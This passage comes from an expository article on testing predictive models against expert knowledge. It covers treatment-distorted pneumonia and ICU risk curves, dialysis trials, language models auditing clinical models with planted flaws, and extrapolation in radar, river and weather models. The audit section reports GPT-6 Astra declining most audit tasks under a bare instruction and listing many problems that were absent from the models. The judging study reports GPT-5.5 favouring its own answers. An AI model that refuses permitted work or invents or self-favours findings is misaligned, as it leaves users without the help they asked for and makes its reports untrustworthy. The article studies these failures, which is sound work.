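| 3 | 15% | 15% | 0% | 15% |
| 4 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| 5 | 25% | 15% | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 30% | 15% | 80% | 18% |
| 7 | 35% | 15% | 100% | 15% |

With a strict threshold, observed risk climbs to almost 25% just below level 5, then drops to 15%. With a loose threshold, it rises to a rounded peak and then declines. In both cases, untreated patients between levels 3 and 5 face more risk than necessary. If doctors started treatment too early, at level 2, observed risk would jump from 10% to 15% at the threshold.

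Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight cases by combining strict and loose thresholds with four kinds of treatment benefit. A treatment could flatten the risk, limit it, lower the measurement itself or reduce risk by a constant amount. Every odd shape that resulted was a jump or a reversal.

A curve with no jump or reversal can still mislead. If doctors in the example treated everyone from level 3 up, the best possible threshold, observed risk would rise to 15% and stay there. At level 7, that would be 20 percentage points below the untreated risk.

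### Testing for a jump and a reversal

Lengerich and colleagues build their curves from small decision trees. This makes each curve a series of steps, most of them too small to matter. To test whether one step is a real jump, they replace it with a straight slope that joins the curve on either side, and compare how well the two versions explain who died:

jump score = log-likelihood with the step − log-likelihood with the slope

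The likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to the outcomes that occurred. Suppose 10% of the 200 patients just below a threshold died, as did 20% of the 200 just above it. A risk curve with a step at the threshold would make those outcomes roughly four times as probable as a smoothly sloping curve would, which is weak evidence for the step. With the same death rates and 2,000 patients on each side, the ratio would be several hundred thousand.

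Testing the curve on the same patients used to fit it favors the steps, because they were chosen to suit those patients. The researchers therefore repeat the fitting on 100 resamples of the data and report how much the score varies. This helps identify jumps that depend on a handful of patients.

The test for a reversal uses only the direction of each step, not its size. In the last column of the table, the steps between levels are up, up, up, down, down. A changepoint algorithm, which finds where a sequence starts to behave differently, would look for the switch after level 5. The researchers search only for peaks. Valleys are common and usually harmless, because many measurements are healthy in a middle range and dangerous on either side. In the pneumonia data, the creatinine curve had a valley at 1 mg/dL, a healthy level, and a suspicious peak at 3.5.

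Neither test identifies the cause. A hidden confounder can also distort a curve, as intubation did in the Boston data. Caruana and colleagues found small jumps in pneumonia risk at ages 67 and 86. They thought the first might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance, and the second might reflect doctors treating patients over 85 differently or be an artefact of the model.

### Three versions of the same hospital's records

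If treatment shapes the curves, they should change when treatment changes. Lengerich and colleagues fitted separate models to MIMIC-II (24,509 hospital stays), MIMIC-III (27,349) and MIMIC-IV (76,540). They describe these datasets as spanning three decades of intensive care at the Boston hospital.

Some of the suspicious shapes became less pronounced. In the oldest data, risk rose steeply as blood urea nitrogen, another sign of kidney trouble, went from 20 to 35 mg/dL, and then levelled off. The rise was much smaller in the newer data. Jumps at ages 50, 55 and 60 also became smoother, although one at 80 remained in all three versions.

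The reversal in the sodium curve remained. Risk was lowest in the healthy range, 135 to 145 mEq/L, and increased on both sides. But above 150 it began to fall, and the models gave patients above 155 a lower risk than patients at 145. In MIMIC-IV, doctors gave more water and electrolytes to patients above 150, which is consistent with treating severe cases aggressively and mild ones too little.

For creatinine, the reversal became stronger between MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. Risk in MIMIC-IV peaked at 3.5 mg/dL and then declined. The same value is a cut-off in APACHE II and SOFA, two scores hospitals use to measure how ill a patient is. In APACHE II, however, risk only goes up as creatinine rises. Use of continuous dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood around the clock, increased sharply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6.

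These comparisons are suggestive, but the three datasets are not independent, because MIMIC-III includes many of the MIMIC-II patients, with rebuilt records. The overlap would make changes in medical practice look smaller than they were, and rebuilding the records could alter a curve even if practice had not changed.

### Why other models find the same pattern

One way to check a strange result is to see whether a different kind of model reproduces it. The asthma effect appeared in the readable rules and logistic regression in the 1990s, and again in the GAM. Lengerich and colleagues report that the effects of asthma, chest pain and lung disease did not depend on the type of model or the algorithm. They argue that any accurate model trained on the MIMIC data has learned that very high sodium is less dangerous than moderately high sodium.

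This agreement makes it unlikely that the pattern is a quirk of one method. It is not evidence against the treatment explanation, because all the models learned from the same treated patients. Testing on held-back data has the same weakness, because those patients were also treated. The methods agree less about jumps in risk, because those that fit smooth curves can miss them altogether.

Whether such a curve is wrong depends on what people use it for. A hospital can use the sodium curve as it is to forecast deaths under its present care, but not to decide who needs treatment, because it might then withhold fluids from patients whose risk is low only because they receive them. Lengerich and colleagues add that a system designed to minimise predicted risk could recommend keeping a patient's creatinine high.

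### Does a dip mean that earlier treatment would help?

Lengerich and colleagues suggest that if dialysis lowers the risk of patients with very high creatinine, giving it more widely to patients with lower levels might save lives.

This is right only if dialysis causes the fall in the curve and also helps patients who are less ill by enough to outweigh its harms. The first condition is plausible but uncertain. The researchers report that patients with very high creatinine had a lower risk than patients with healthy levels. Dialysis replaces only part of what a kidney does, so it is hard to see how dialysis alone could lower their risk below that of people whose kidneys work.

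The patients at the two ends of the curve may be different. Some people with very high creatinine have had kidney failure for years, receive regular dialysis and are in hospital for another reason, whereas a patient whose creatinine has just reached 3.5 may have kidneys failing from a severe infection. The model may also have split the effect of kidney failure between creatinine and urea nitrogen, which tend to rise together, in which case neither curve can be interpreted alone.

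A randomised trial had already tested earlier dialysis. Bagshaw, Wald and colleagues (2020) enrolled 3,019 critically ill patients with severe acute kidney injury at 168 hospitals in 15 countries. Their average creatinine was about 3.5 mg/dL, at the peak of the curve. The trial assigned half of them to start dialysis within 12 hours. For the other half, it discouraged dialysis unless a specific complication developed or the injury lasted more than 72 hours, and 38% of this group never had dialysis.

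After 90 days, 43.9% of the early group and 43.7% of the other group had died. Among survivors, 10.4% of the early group still needed dialysis, compared with 6.0% of the other group. Adverse events were also more common with early treatment (23.0% vs. 16.5%).

In *A Bayesian reanalysis of the Standard versus Accelerated Initiation of Renal-Replacement Therapy*, Zampieri, da Costa and colleagues (2022) estimated that early dialysis lowered the death rate by only 0.4 percentage points, with a range from 3.5 points lower to 3.0 points higher, even when they assumed in advance that it was likely to help. The original trial had been designed to detect a reduction of 6 points.

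Other trials mostly agree. *Prevention and Management of Perioperative Acute Kidney Injury* (2025) cites a combined analysis of 13 trials with 5,193 patients, in which early dialysis did not reduce deaths but caused more low blood pressure and infections. *Accelerated versus standard initiation of renal replacement therapy for critically ill patients* (2021) combined ten trials and also found no overall effect on deaths, but it found fewer deaths with early treatment among surgical patients and among patients on continuous dialysis. Lengerich and colleagues studied continuous dialysis, so the idea may deserve its own trial, although subgroup results like these are often not confirmed by later studies.

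The trial by Bagshaw and colleagues is strong evidence against the idea that most patients near the peak in risk would live longer if they started dialysis sooner. But it left out patients who needed dialysis urgently, and admitted others only if their doctors saw no clear reason to start at once or to wait. It therefore does not rule out a benefit from dialysis, which could still explain part of the fall in risk at very high creatinine.

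More analysis of hospital records is unlikely to settle whether early dialysis improves survival. *The early bird in renal rescue* (2025) used MIMIC-IV to imitate a trial of early dialysis, adjusting for differences between patients. One method put the 90-day death rate about 35% lower with early treatment, while another, applied to the same patients, indicated no benefit and possibly worse survival.

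A sharp jump in a risk curve can sometimes support a stronger conclusion than a rounded peak. If doctors always start a treatment when blood pressure falls below 80, patients at 79 and 81 are much alike except that only those at 79 receive it. The difference in their death rates estimates the treatment's effect near 80, but not at 100. This method, called regression discontinuity, works poorly when doctors apply the threshold loosely, because their reasons for treating some patients and not others may not be in the records. To show that treatment should start earlier, researchers would still need to randomly assign patients whose pressure is still above 80 to receive treatment or not, and count harms as well as deaths.

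### Comparing learned cut points with guidelines

Medical guidelines also contain thresholds, which makes them another expert to compare with a model. Deng, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable unit-aware thresholds in symbolic regression via logistic-gated operators*, developed a method that learns explicit cut points. It searches for a short formula that fits the data, and the formula can include gates of the form

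gate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(x − b)))

The gate is close to 0 when the input x is well below b, and close to 1 when x is well above it. A larger a makes the switch more abrupt. The computer works with standardised inputs, so afterwards it converts b to ordinary units:

cut point = average of the input + b × its standard deviation

If blood glucose averaged 110 mg/dL with a standard deviation of 30, a b of −0.4 would mean a cut point of 98 mg/dL.

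The researchers applied this to MIMIC-IV, eICU (an intensive-care database from many hospitals) and NHANES (a US health survey). They ran the search ten times on each dataset and took the median cut point. Of the 13 cut points with a guideline value for comparison, four were within 10% of that value and seven were within 20%. Eight of the 13 appear below.

| Input | Data | Learned cut point | Guideline | Gap |
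|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fasting glucose | NHANES | 99.0 mg/dL | 100 mg/dL | 1% |
| Waist | NHANES | 92.7 cm | 88 cm | 5% |
| Mean arterial pressure | MIMIC-IV | 69.9 mmHg | 65 mmHg | 8% |
| Blood oxygen saturation | eICU | 76% | 92% | 17% |
| Lactate | eICU | 2.52 mmol/L | 2.0 mmol/L | 26% |
| Coma score | eICU | 12.9 | 8 | 61% |
| Triglycerides | NHANES | 29.9 mg/dL | 150 mg/dL | 80% |
| Lactate | MIMIC-IV | 4.72 mmol/L | 2.0 mmol/L | 136% |

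A learned cut point can be far from the guideline value and still be useful. Lactate, which rises when the body's tissues are short of oxygen, is an example. In MIMIC-IV, the guideline value of 2.0 identified 77% of the high-risk patients and correctly cleared 82% of the others. The learned value of 4.72 identified only 18% but cleared 98%, so it worked as an alarm for extreme cases. The learned triglyceride cut point was useless because it labelled almost everyone as high-risk, and Deng and colleagues say a reviewer should reject it.

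The percentage gap is a crude measure. An oxygen saturation of 76% is far more serious than one of 92%, yet the 76% cut point is closer to its guideline by percentage than the eICU lactate value, which is off by only about half a unit. If the guideline came with a range of acceptable values, dividing the gap by the expert's uncertainty, as in the farmhouse example, would be a more sensible way to compare the two.

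Another problem is that the models predicted a risk score, which the researchers had calculated from the same inputs, rather than death. A cut point that matches a guideline may therefore show only that the method has recovered part of how the score was built. Deng and colleagues treat agreement with guidelines as a check on plausibility, not as evidence that a cut point is medically right.

In a model that does predict deaths, a match between a learned cut point and a guideline would be hard to interpret for another reason. The danger itself may increase at that value, or doctors who follow the guideline may start treating patients at it. For example, the creatinine peak in MIMIC-IV coincides with the cut-off in APACHE II and SOFA, and Lengerich and colleagues take this as a sign that treatment changes there.

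## Can a language model take the place of the expert?

Expert review is slow. Judging all the original rules of the Boston model would have taken each clinician about 11 hours. Formal methods of collecting expert opinion are even slower. *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (2025) describes one in which organisers train the experts, question them separately and then hold group discussions until they agree.

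A large language model is a program trained to produce text using a vast amount of existing writing, including much of what researchers have published. Within minutes, it can generate answers to hundreds of questions such as whether high creatinine should raise the risk of death. If those answers were as good as a clinician's, it would be practical to check every rule and curve in a predictive model.

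### GPT-4 and the pneumonia curves

Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, tested how well GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, could read additive models. They trained the models, wrote out each risk curve as a list of intervals and values, and gave GPT-4 one curve at a time, because a whole model was too long for it. GPT-4 read the correct value off a curve in 64 of 75 attempts and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, read the correct value in 3 of the 75 attempts and found the largest jump in 9 of the 31 curves.

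When asked what was surprising about the creatinine curve from the pneumonia data, GPT-4 picked out the reversal above about 5 mg/dL. It suggested that too few patients might have such high levels, or that those patients might have received more aggressive care. A clinician rated the answer accurate and potentially useful.

GPT-4 might have been repeating text about pneumonia from its training data. To test for this kind of problem, the researchers took a model of who survived the Titanic and swapped the values for men and women. GPT-4's description changed to match the altered model and described the new result as counterintuitive.

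Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, had GPT-4 rank the surprises in the whole pneumonia model. GPT-4 correctly listed negative values for albumin, a blood protein, which are impossible. But it also listed the fall in risk as blood pressure rises, which is expected because very low blood pressure is a well-known danger sign. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for surprises without giving it any model, it invented five.

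These were demonstrations on a few examples. Without a list of known faults, nobody could count how many GPT-4 had missed.

### A blinded audit with planted flaws

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) solved this problem by planting the faults themselves. They used public records from the International Stroke Trial, which tested aspirin and heparin in 19,435 patients in the 1990s. Each record has 25 inputs, such as age, blood pressure and drowsiness. They used the 11,749 patients who joined the trial by March 1995 for training and the 7,686 who joined later for testing.

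The researchers trained four kinds of model: logistic regression, an additive model, boosted trees and a neural network. They trained each kind once to predict death within six months and once to predict death or dependency at six months. This gave eight clean models, with AUCs of about 0.79. They then made three flawed copies of each, for a total of 32 models. Each copy had one of these flaws:

- An underestimated subgroup. The copy subtracts 1.0 from the log-odds for patients who meet two or three conditions, such as women who have lost half their field of vision. A predicted risk of 30% becomes about 14%.
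- A reversed risk factor. The copy subtracts twice the factor's effect. If drowsiness added 0.8 to the log-odds in the clean model, it now contributes 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.8, so drowsy patients appear safer.
- An implausible step. The copy adds or subtracts 1.0 above an arbitrary value, such as a systolic blood pressure of 159.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model. It could write code that sent invented patients to a model and returned the predicted log-odds, but it had no access to the model's internals or any patient records. The researchers asked it to describe what the model computed and list its problems and any unexpected relationships. They did not mention that they had planted anything. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times in separate sessions, typically taking 16 minutes.

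A program judged the answers by rules the researchers wrote before training any model. They amended the plan before the first audit, partly because the query tool's error messages had exposed the code that added the flaws. After fixing this, they reviewed all 1,219 queries from these audits and found no attempt to look inside the tool.

### What the audit found, and what else it reported

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs on flawed models (96%). The three runs on each model always agreed, so this amounts to 23 successes on 24 models, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. The flaw it missed was the smallest reversal. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, it listed the planted flaw first. A script the researchers wrote for this purpose found all 24 flaws.

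But GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems, 1,132 in all, of which the program could check 1,089. To pass, a reported step or subgroup had to change the model's log-odds by at least 0.25 on average, and a supposedly reversed factor had to lower the predicted risk on average. The researchers had expected at most 10% to fail. In fact 655 failed, or 60%. They then sorted the failures into the last three columns of this table:

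| Kind of problem | Checkable reports | Passed | In the model, but smaller | True for some patients | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Wrong direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

So most of the failed reports described something that was in the model, but 15% of all checkable reports described something the researchers could not find there. The "smaller" group has no lower limit on size, which makes it less reassuring. Nearly all of it consists of steps in the additive models and boosted trees, which are built from steps. The median step was 0.15, enough to move a risk of 30% to about 33%, so a reviewer would have little reason to care about most of them.

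Reports that a factor works in the wrong direction are the closest to a clinician's objection to a rule. Of the 22 of these reports that passed, at least 21 were the planted reversals, so at most one of the other 92 passed.

GPT-6 Astra reported more problems in the clean models than in the flawed ones, an average of 17.3 per run compared with 10.0. It listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models. The first item passed the check in only six of those runs, and in 11 the researchers could not find it in the model. Someone auditing an unknown model therefore can't tell from the list whether it has a serious flaw, although the top of the list is a good place to look if it does.

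Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) also found in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* that healthy models were harder to judge. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a written protocol and the raw numbers inside small networks that decide which radiotherapy requests a physicist should review. It named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks, but cleared only two of five healthy ones without being forced to answer. Comparing the networks' decisions with the protocol on about 400,000 test requests separated all the flawed networks from the healthy ones in under a second.

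### What the script knew

The comparison between GPT-6 Astra and the script was uneven. Liu and Yang wrote the script knowing the three kinds of flaw, and gave it a list of established risk factors with their usual directions of effect. GPT-6 Astra had to supply the medical knowledge and devise its own search. None of the script's 45 reports failed the check, but this was almost guaranteed because the script used the same measurements as the check.

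Even knowing the kinds of flaw to look for, the researchers had to improve the script after an early version found none of the planted subgroups in a trial run. The prompt for GPT-6 Astra also named the three kinds of flaw, so the audit did not test how well the model finds kinds it hasn't been told about, where a script would be least useful.

The audit was also a limited test of medical knowledge. An auditor can find an underestimated subgroup or a sudden step by calculation alone. Only the eight reversals required the auditor to know whether a factor should raise or lower the prediction.

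An earlier experiment supports the view that calculation mattered most. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. When GPT-6 Astra could run calculations, it recovered a planted relationship in all 39 runs, and seeing a network's internal numbers made no measurable difference. When it could not run calculations, it became unreliable on networks with 3,457 of these numbers.

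One of those networks had a more natural fault than the flaws planted in the stroke models. It was trained on records that understated deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families take dying patients home. With the calculator, GPT-6 Astra identified this group almost exactly in all six runs. A script found a similar group but put the age boundary at 70.

The wording of the request also mattered. In runs without the calculator and with only the instruction "Answer the user's request", GPT-6 Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, often because the question left something undefined. When told to make reasonable choices and continue, it declined none of 24.

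None of these audits included clinicians, so they can't show whether a language model flags the same things a specialist would. The nearest comparison, on a different task, is *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), in which specialists and language models judged the same AI answers to clinical questions. The two groups generally agreed on the best tool but ranked the others differently. On a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, the average agreement with specialists was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which favoured its own answers.

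### Describing a model and learning about patients

For each stroke model, GPT-6 Astra also wrote a surrogate, a formula that imitates the model's predictions. The surrogates were accurate, accounting for an average of 97.6% of the variation in the models' log-odds, compared with 95.9% for simpler formulas that the researchers fitted. But the surrogates were also long, with a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the simpler formulas.

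An accurate description of a model can still be wrong about the world. Suppose the heating model's predicted gas use levels off above 120 square metres. The statement "Gas use stops rising above 120 square metres" then describes the model correctly but is false for farmhouses. A flexible model also learns chance patterns in its training data, and an accurate description of it will include them.

Liu and Yang measured how often this happens. From the eight clean models, GPT-6 Astra listed 601 relationships that were not among the established risk factors, such as two inputs together raising the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. They tested each relationship in the later patients, adjusting for all 25 inputs. A relationship held if it had the predicted direction and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. They applied the same test to relationships from three other sources,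 including a regression scan, a program that searches the training records for the strongest statistical candidates.

| Source | Proposed | Held in later patients | Held, among those that passed a check on the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 601 | 68 (11%) | 34 of 103 (33%) |
| Regression scan | 101 | 28 (28%) | 25 of 82 (30%) |
| Strongest interactions in the models | 348 | 35 (10%) | 18 of 79 (23%) |
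| Random pairs of inputs | 348 | 20 (6%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |

The 11% and 28% are not directly comparable, because the scan's shorter list contained only its best candidates. The last column gives a fairer comparison, because it includes only relationships that passed the same statistical test in the training data. In that column, the difference between GPT-6 Astra and the scan could easily be due to chance. Even among these relationships, about two-thirds failed to hold.

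GPT-6 Astra added little that the scan had missed. Many of its relationships were duplicates from different models. After the researchers removed the duplicates, 19 relationships that had passed the training check held in later patients, and the scan had also found 16 of them. GPT-6 Astra's estimates of which relationships would hold were only weakly predictive, with an AUC of 0.66.

A small test in another field also produced few new ideas. In *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026), three language models acted as experts and proposed 25 rules that a surrogate for a physical simulation should obey. A panel of other language models kept four, none of which was a new type of rule.

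Retraining a model on resamples of the same data does not always reveal a pattern that arose by chance. Liu and Yang wrote the relationships in their simulations, so they knew which ones were real. Three networks trained on resamples of one group of patients still agreed on several interactions that did not exist. Refitting a risk curve on 100 resamples, as in the pneumonia study, could miss the same kind of error.

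### Can it supply the expected value and its uncertainty?

The discrepancy score from the farmhouse example requires an expected value and an honest "give or take" from the expert. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) prompted language models for both. For each input in a prediction problem, the model produced an estimate of how strongly the input would affect the outcome, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. They then used these estimates as a starting point for fitting a regression to a small amount of data.

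The language model's expected values contained useful knowledge. On New York home sales from May and June 2026, too recent for the model to have seen, they reduced prediction error by 5.8% compared with the best standard method when only 20 sales were available to learn from. The benefit disappeared by 100 sales. Across 18 other problems, the expected values clearly helped on six and clearly hurt on four. In three problems built from formulas, the model got the direction of every real effect right but was often wrong about the size.

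The stated uncertainties were unreliable. The 95% intervals contained between 10% and 100% of the true effects, depending on the dataset. Dividing a discrepancy by one of these uncertainties could therefore give a score several times too large or too small.

An average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single answer. The errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, reworded questions and models from two companies. Treating the 20 answers as independent would divide the uncertainty by √20, or about 4.5, and raise a harmless score of 1 to 4.5, above the usual cutoff of 3 in history matching. Most of these experiments used a small, cheap model, so the figures may differ for the strongest models.

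Much of the shared error arose because the language models tended to give each input's overall association with the outcome, whereas a regression needs the input's effect with the other inputs held fixed. For example, larger homes may burn more gas partly because they are older, in which case a model that includes age should give floor area a smaller effect. An additive model's curves also hold the other inputs fixed, so a language model could dispute a correct curve.

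The answers also depend heavily on how the inputs are labelled. When Zou and Liu removed the names of the inputs, the stronger of their two main models predicted no effect from any of them. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) gave language models examples that fitted more than one relationship. The models' predictions typically followed the relationship the names implied, and swapping the names reversed the predicted relationship in all 25 tasks. If someone has mislabelled a column in a hospital database, a language model's predictions will tend to follow the wrong label.

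### Does it repeat published errors?

An expert is useful for checking a model because the expert's knowledge doesn't come from the model's training data. A language model may lack that independence. The pneumonia records were never public, but Lengerich and colleagues note that GPT-4's training data may include papers about earlier models trained on those records. The stroke trial is public and has been analysed many times, so a language model may have learned from it too. If a language model's knowledge comes from the same patients as the prediction model, agreement between the two is little evidence that either is right.

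A language model may also have learned from papers that journals have retracted. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, found about 12,200 retracted papers in a public collection of scientific papers used to train language models, including 48% of the retracted health and biology papers he looked for. In a sample of the retracted papers, 79% had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the collection. The study does not show that any model's answers came from these papers. Gracia co-founded a company that develops tools for finding such errors.

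*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three freely downloadable models on 161 widely discussed retracted papers. Each model described more than 80% of them as not retracted. All three were wrong on the same 125 papers, compared with about 98 expected if their errors had been independent, so a second model often repeats the first one's mistake. The models could not search the web to check whether a paper had been retracted.

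Asking the models to find errors themselves was no substitute. When Thelwall asked them about "clear errors" in the methods of published papers, they reported some in most of the papers. In a manual check of 30 papers, the claimed errors were plausible in only two.

Clinicians can be misled by the same papers as language models, but they also see patients. The spread of clinicians' answers gives some idea of how uncertain they are, whereas several language models may agree because they learned from the same text.

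Language models can give better answers when they are given current information about corrections. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages of European law and asked which version applied. They chose the corrected version 53% of the time, close to chance. When he labelled each version with its date and marked which one was the correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time. A hospital that uses a language model to review risk curves would probably get better results by giving it up-to-date guidelines and retraction notices than by relying on what it learned in training.

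## How can known cause and effect test a model beyond its training data?

A clinician or a language model can often judge whether an input should raise a prediction, but seldom by exactly how much. In heating or physics, experts can sometimes give both the direction and the size of an effect, even for conditions nobody has recorded, so they can test a model under those conditions without outcome data.

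### Moving one input past the training range

The tester starts from a realistic case and changes one input in small steps until it is well outside the training range, holding the other inputs fixed. At each step, the tester compares the change in the prediction with the change the expert expects, and marks the point where they begin to disagree.

Suppose a block of flats needs 10 more units of gas a day for every degree the temperature falls below 20 °C, and a model built from decision trees was trained only on days at −5 °C or warmer. The thresholds in the trees' yes-or-no questions come from those days, so no question can separate a day at −6 °C from one at −15 °C, and the model predicts the same gas use for both.

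| Temperature | Engineer | Tree model | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| 0 °C | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| −5 °C | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| −10 °C | 300 | 250 | 50 |
| −15 °C | 350 | 250 | 100 |

Held-back data from the same winters would not reveal this fault. If the engineer's figures are accurate to within 15 units and the flag threshold is a score of 3, a flag requires a gap of more than 45 units. The gap is that large only below −9.5 °C, so the flag covers only part of the range in which the model is wrong.

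The engineer's rule can also be wrong. If the boiler can burn at most 320 units a day, demand stops rising at −12 °C. At −15 °C, the model's prediction would then be 70 units too low and the engineer's 30 units too high.

Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *LAWFUL*, ran a test of this kind on a neural network that predicts radar readings from motion-capture recordings of a walking person. The expert was the Doppler law:

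frequency shift = 2 × speed towards the radar ÷ wavelength

The researchers multiplied the speed towards or away from the radar by factors between −2 and 2, without changing the sideways motion. By the law, the frequency shift should change by the same factor. The network's output matched the law closely for factors between −1.16 and 1.16, with an agreement score of 0.988 out of 1, but not outside that range. The researchers also scaled only the sideways motion, which should barely affect the reading, and the network's output changed little.

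They warn that the gap at high speeds could have more than one cause. The fastest overall body speed in the training data was 2.24 metres per second, and the radar cannot measure speeds above 2.6 metres per second. Multiplying speeds by more than 1.16 can therefore take them beyond both the training data and the radar's range.

### Rivers in a warmer climate

To predict how rivers will respond to climate change, a model must work in conditions that no river gauge has recorded. Wi and Steinschneider (2024), in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, studied 212 river basins around the Great Lakes. They trained an LSTM, a neural network with a memory for past inputs, on 141 of the basins and compared it with three process-based models, which represent snow, soil and evaporation with equations.

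On the other 71 basins, the network was more accurate. Its median score on a common measure of fit, where 1 is perfect, was above 0.71. The process-based models scored between 0.54 and 0.58 when they used settings from neighbouring basins.

The researchers then raised all temperatures by 4 °C and left the rainfall unchanged. Warmer air takes up more water, so less should reach the river, except where melting glaciers add to the flow. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, a network trained on 15 Californian basins often predicted more water instead of less. A network trained on 531 basins across the United States made this mistake less often.

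The Great Lakes network got the direction right, so the question was whether the size of the drop was realistic. That depends on evaporation demand, the amount of water the air would take up if the ground never ran dry. Each model received an estimate of this demand as an input, and hydrologists have several ways to calculate it. The Hamon formula uses only temperature and day length:

demand = 1.2 × 29.8 × hours of daylight × e ÷ (T + 273.2)

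Here T is the temperature in °C and e is the pressure of water vapour in saturated air at that temperature. Warming a day from 10 °C to 14 °C raises e from about 1.23 to 1.60 kilopascals and raises demand by 28%. The Priestley–Taylor formula instead calculates demand from the energy that reaches the ground, and temperature mainly changes the share of that energy that goes into evaporation. If the energy stays the same, this warming raises demand by only about 10%.

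### An expert answer that depends on the formula

The choice of formula changed the expected answer by more than a factor of two. The process-based models predicted median drops in average flow of 17% to 25% with the Hamon formula and 6% to 9% with Priestley–Taylor. The network predicted a drop of about 20% with either formula.

The network's predicted water loss is consistent with the Hamon results but at least twice as large as the Priestley–Taylor results imply. A reviewer who did not know which formula to trust, and accepted anything from 6% to 25%, would not flag it.

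Wi and Steinschneider trust the energy-based figures more because earlier research found that temperature-based formulas exaggerate drying in a warmer climate. These formulas work for the past because warm seasons are also sunny, but climate change raises temperature without a matching rise in sunlight. The historical records could not show which formula to trust, since both gave similar demand for the past and the models fitted about equally well with either.

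The researchers also made a comparison that depends less on which formula is right. If demand rises less, a model should predict less water loss. The process-based models did, but the network's predicted losses barely changed. It had apparently learned to predict water loss from temperature and made little use of the demand figure.

More varied training data did not solve the problem. The network trained on 531 basins had learned from places much warmer than the Great Lakes, yet it predicted a median drop in flow of about 25% for the Great Lakes basins. The researchers compared pairs of basins with nearly the same rainfall. Where one basin was 4 °C warmer, its flow was about 20% lower on average, close to the network's prediction. But the warmer basins also received about 9% more sunlight. The network seems to have learned how warm places differ from cool ones, which is a poor guide to what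 happens when one place warms and its sunlight stays the same. Temperature and sunlight varied too closely together for the network to separate their effects, even though sunlight was one of its inputs and therefore not a hidden confounder.

Building physics into the network helped only with the right constraint. A version that had to account for all the water entering a basin still responded too little to the choice of formula. A version that also capped water loss at the evaporation demand responded much as the process-based models did. This agreement is partly built in, because the cap is itself expert knowledge. The capped version also matched satellite-based estimates of evaporation much better, but those estimates use the Priestley–Taylor formula too.

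The process-based models are not fully independent of the network's training data. Their equations come from hydrology, but the researchers tuned the models' settings on river records from the same region and period. If those records contain a systematic error, the network and the process-based models could share it.

### Hiding the strongest storms

Nobody can check the river predictions until the climate has warmed. Researchers can test weather models more strictly by leaving extreme events out of the training data and then seeing whether the models predict them.

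Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, ran such a test on FourCastNet, an AI model that forecasts global weather in six-hour steps. Its training data was ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They removed from this data every moment between 1979 and 2015 when the air pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this cut-off removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above.

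The cut removed a quarter of the training data, and that loss alone might have harmed the model. The researchers therefore trained a control version for which they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. They trained five copies of each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa.

The control version forecast these storms about as well as a version trained on all the data. The version trained without strong storms forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast started with an already strong storm, it predicted that the storm would weaken. Like the tree model on a very cold day, it stayed close to the most extreme cases in its training data. It forecast moderate storms in place of devastating ones, with no sign that anything was wrong.

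Standard scores did not reveal the problem. All three versions were about equally accurate on global weather and on weaker cyclones, and the version trained without strong storms predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well as the full version. Checking the physics would not have distinguished the versions either, because even the full version broke the balance between wind and pressure found in real cyclones.

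The experiment also shows that the limits of the training data are hard to define. The reduced data still contained many pressures below 988 hPa from winter storms outside the tropics, but those storms form differently and did not help the model predict strong tropical cyclones. When the researchers removed strong cyclones from only one ocean, the model could still predict some of them there, and for 3 of 13 storms in the western Pacific it did about as well as the model trained on the full data. A check against the global range of pressures would have classified all these storms as familiar, but a check against the local range would have flagged the Pacific ones as unfamiliar.

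Sun and colleagues tested one fairly early model, partly because training one copy took about a week on four processors. They expect other AI weather models to have the same weakness because they learn in a similar way, but the experiment does not test this. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three newer models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use outperformed a leading physics-based system by a wider margin near cyclones than worldwide. This is good evidence that AI can forecast rare storms, but nobody had removed strong storms from these models' training data, so it does not show whether the models could forecast such storms without having trained on them.

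### Do AI models fail on record-breaking weather?

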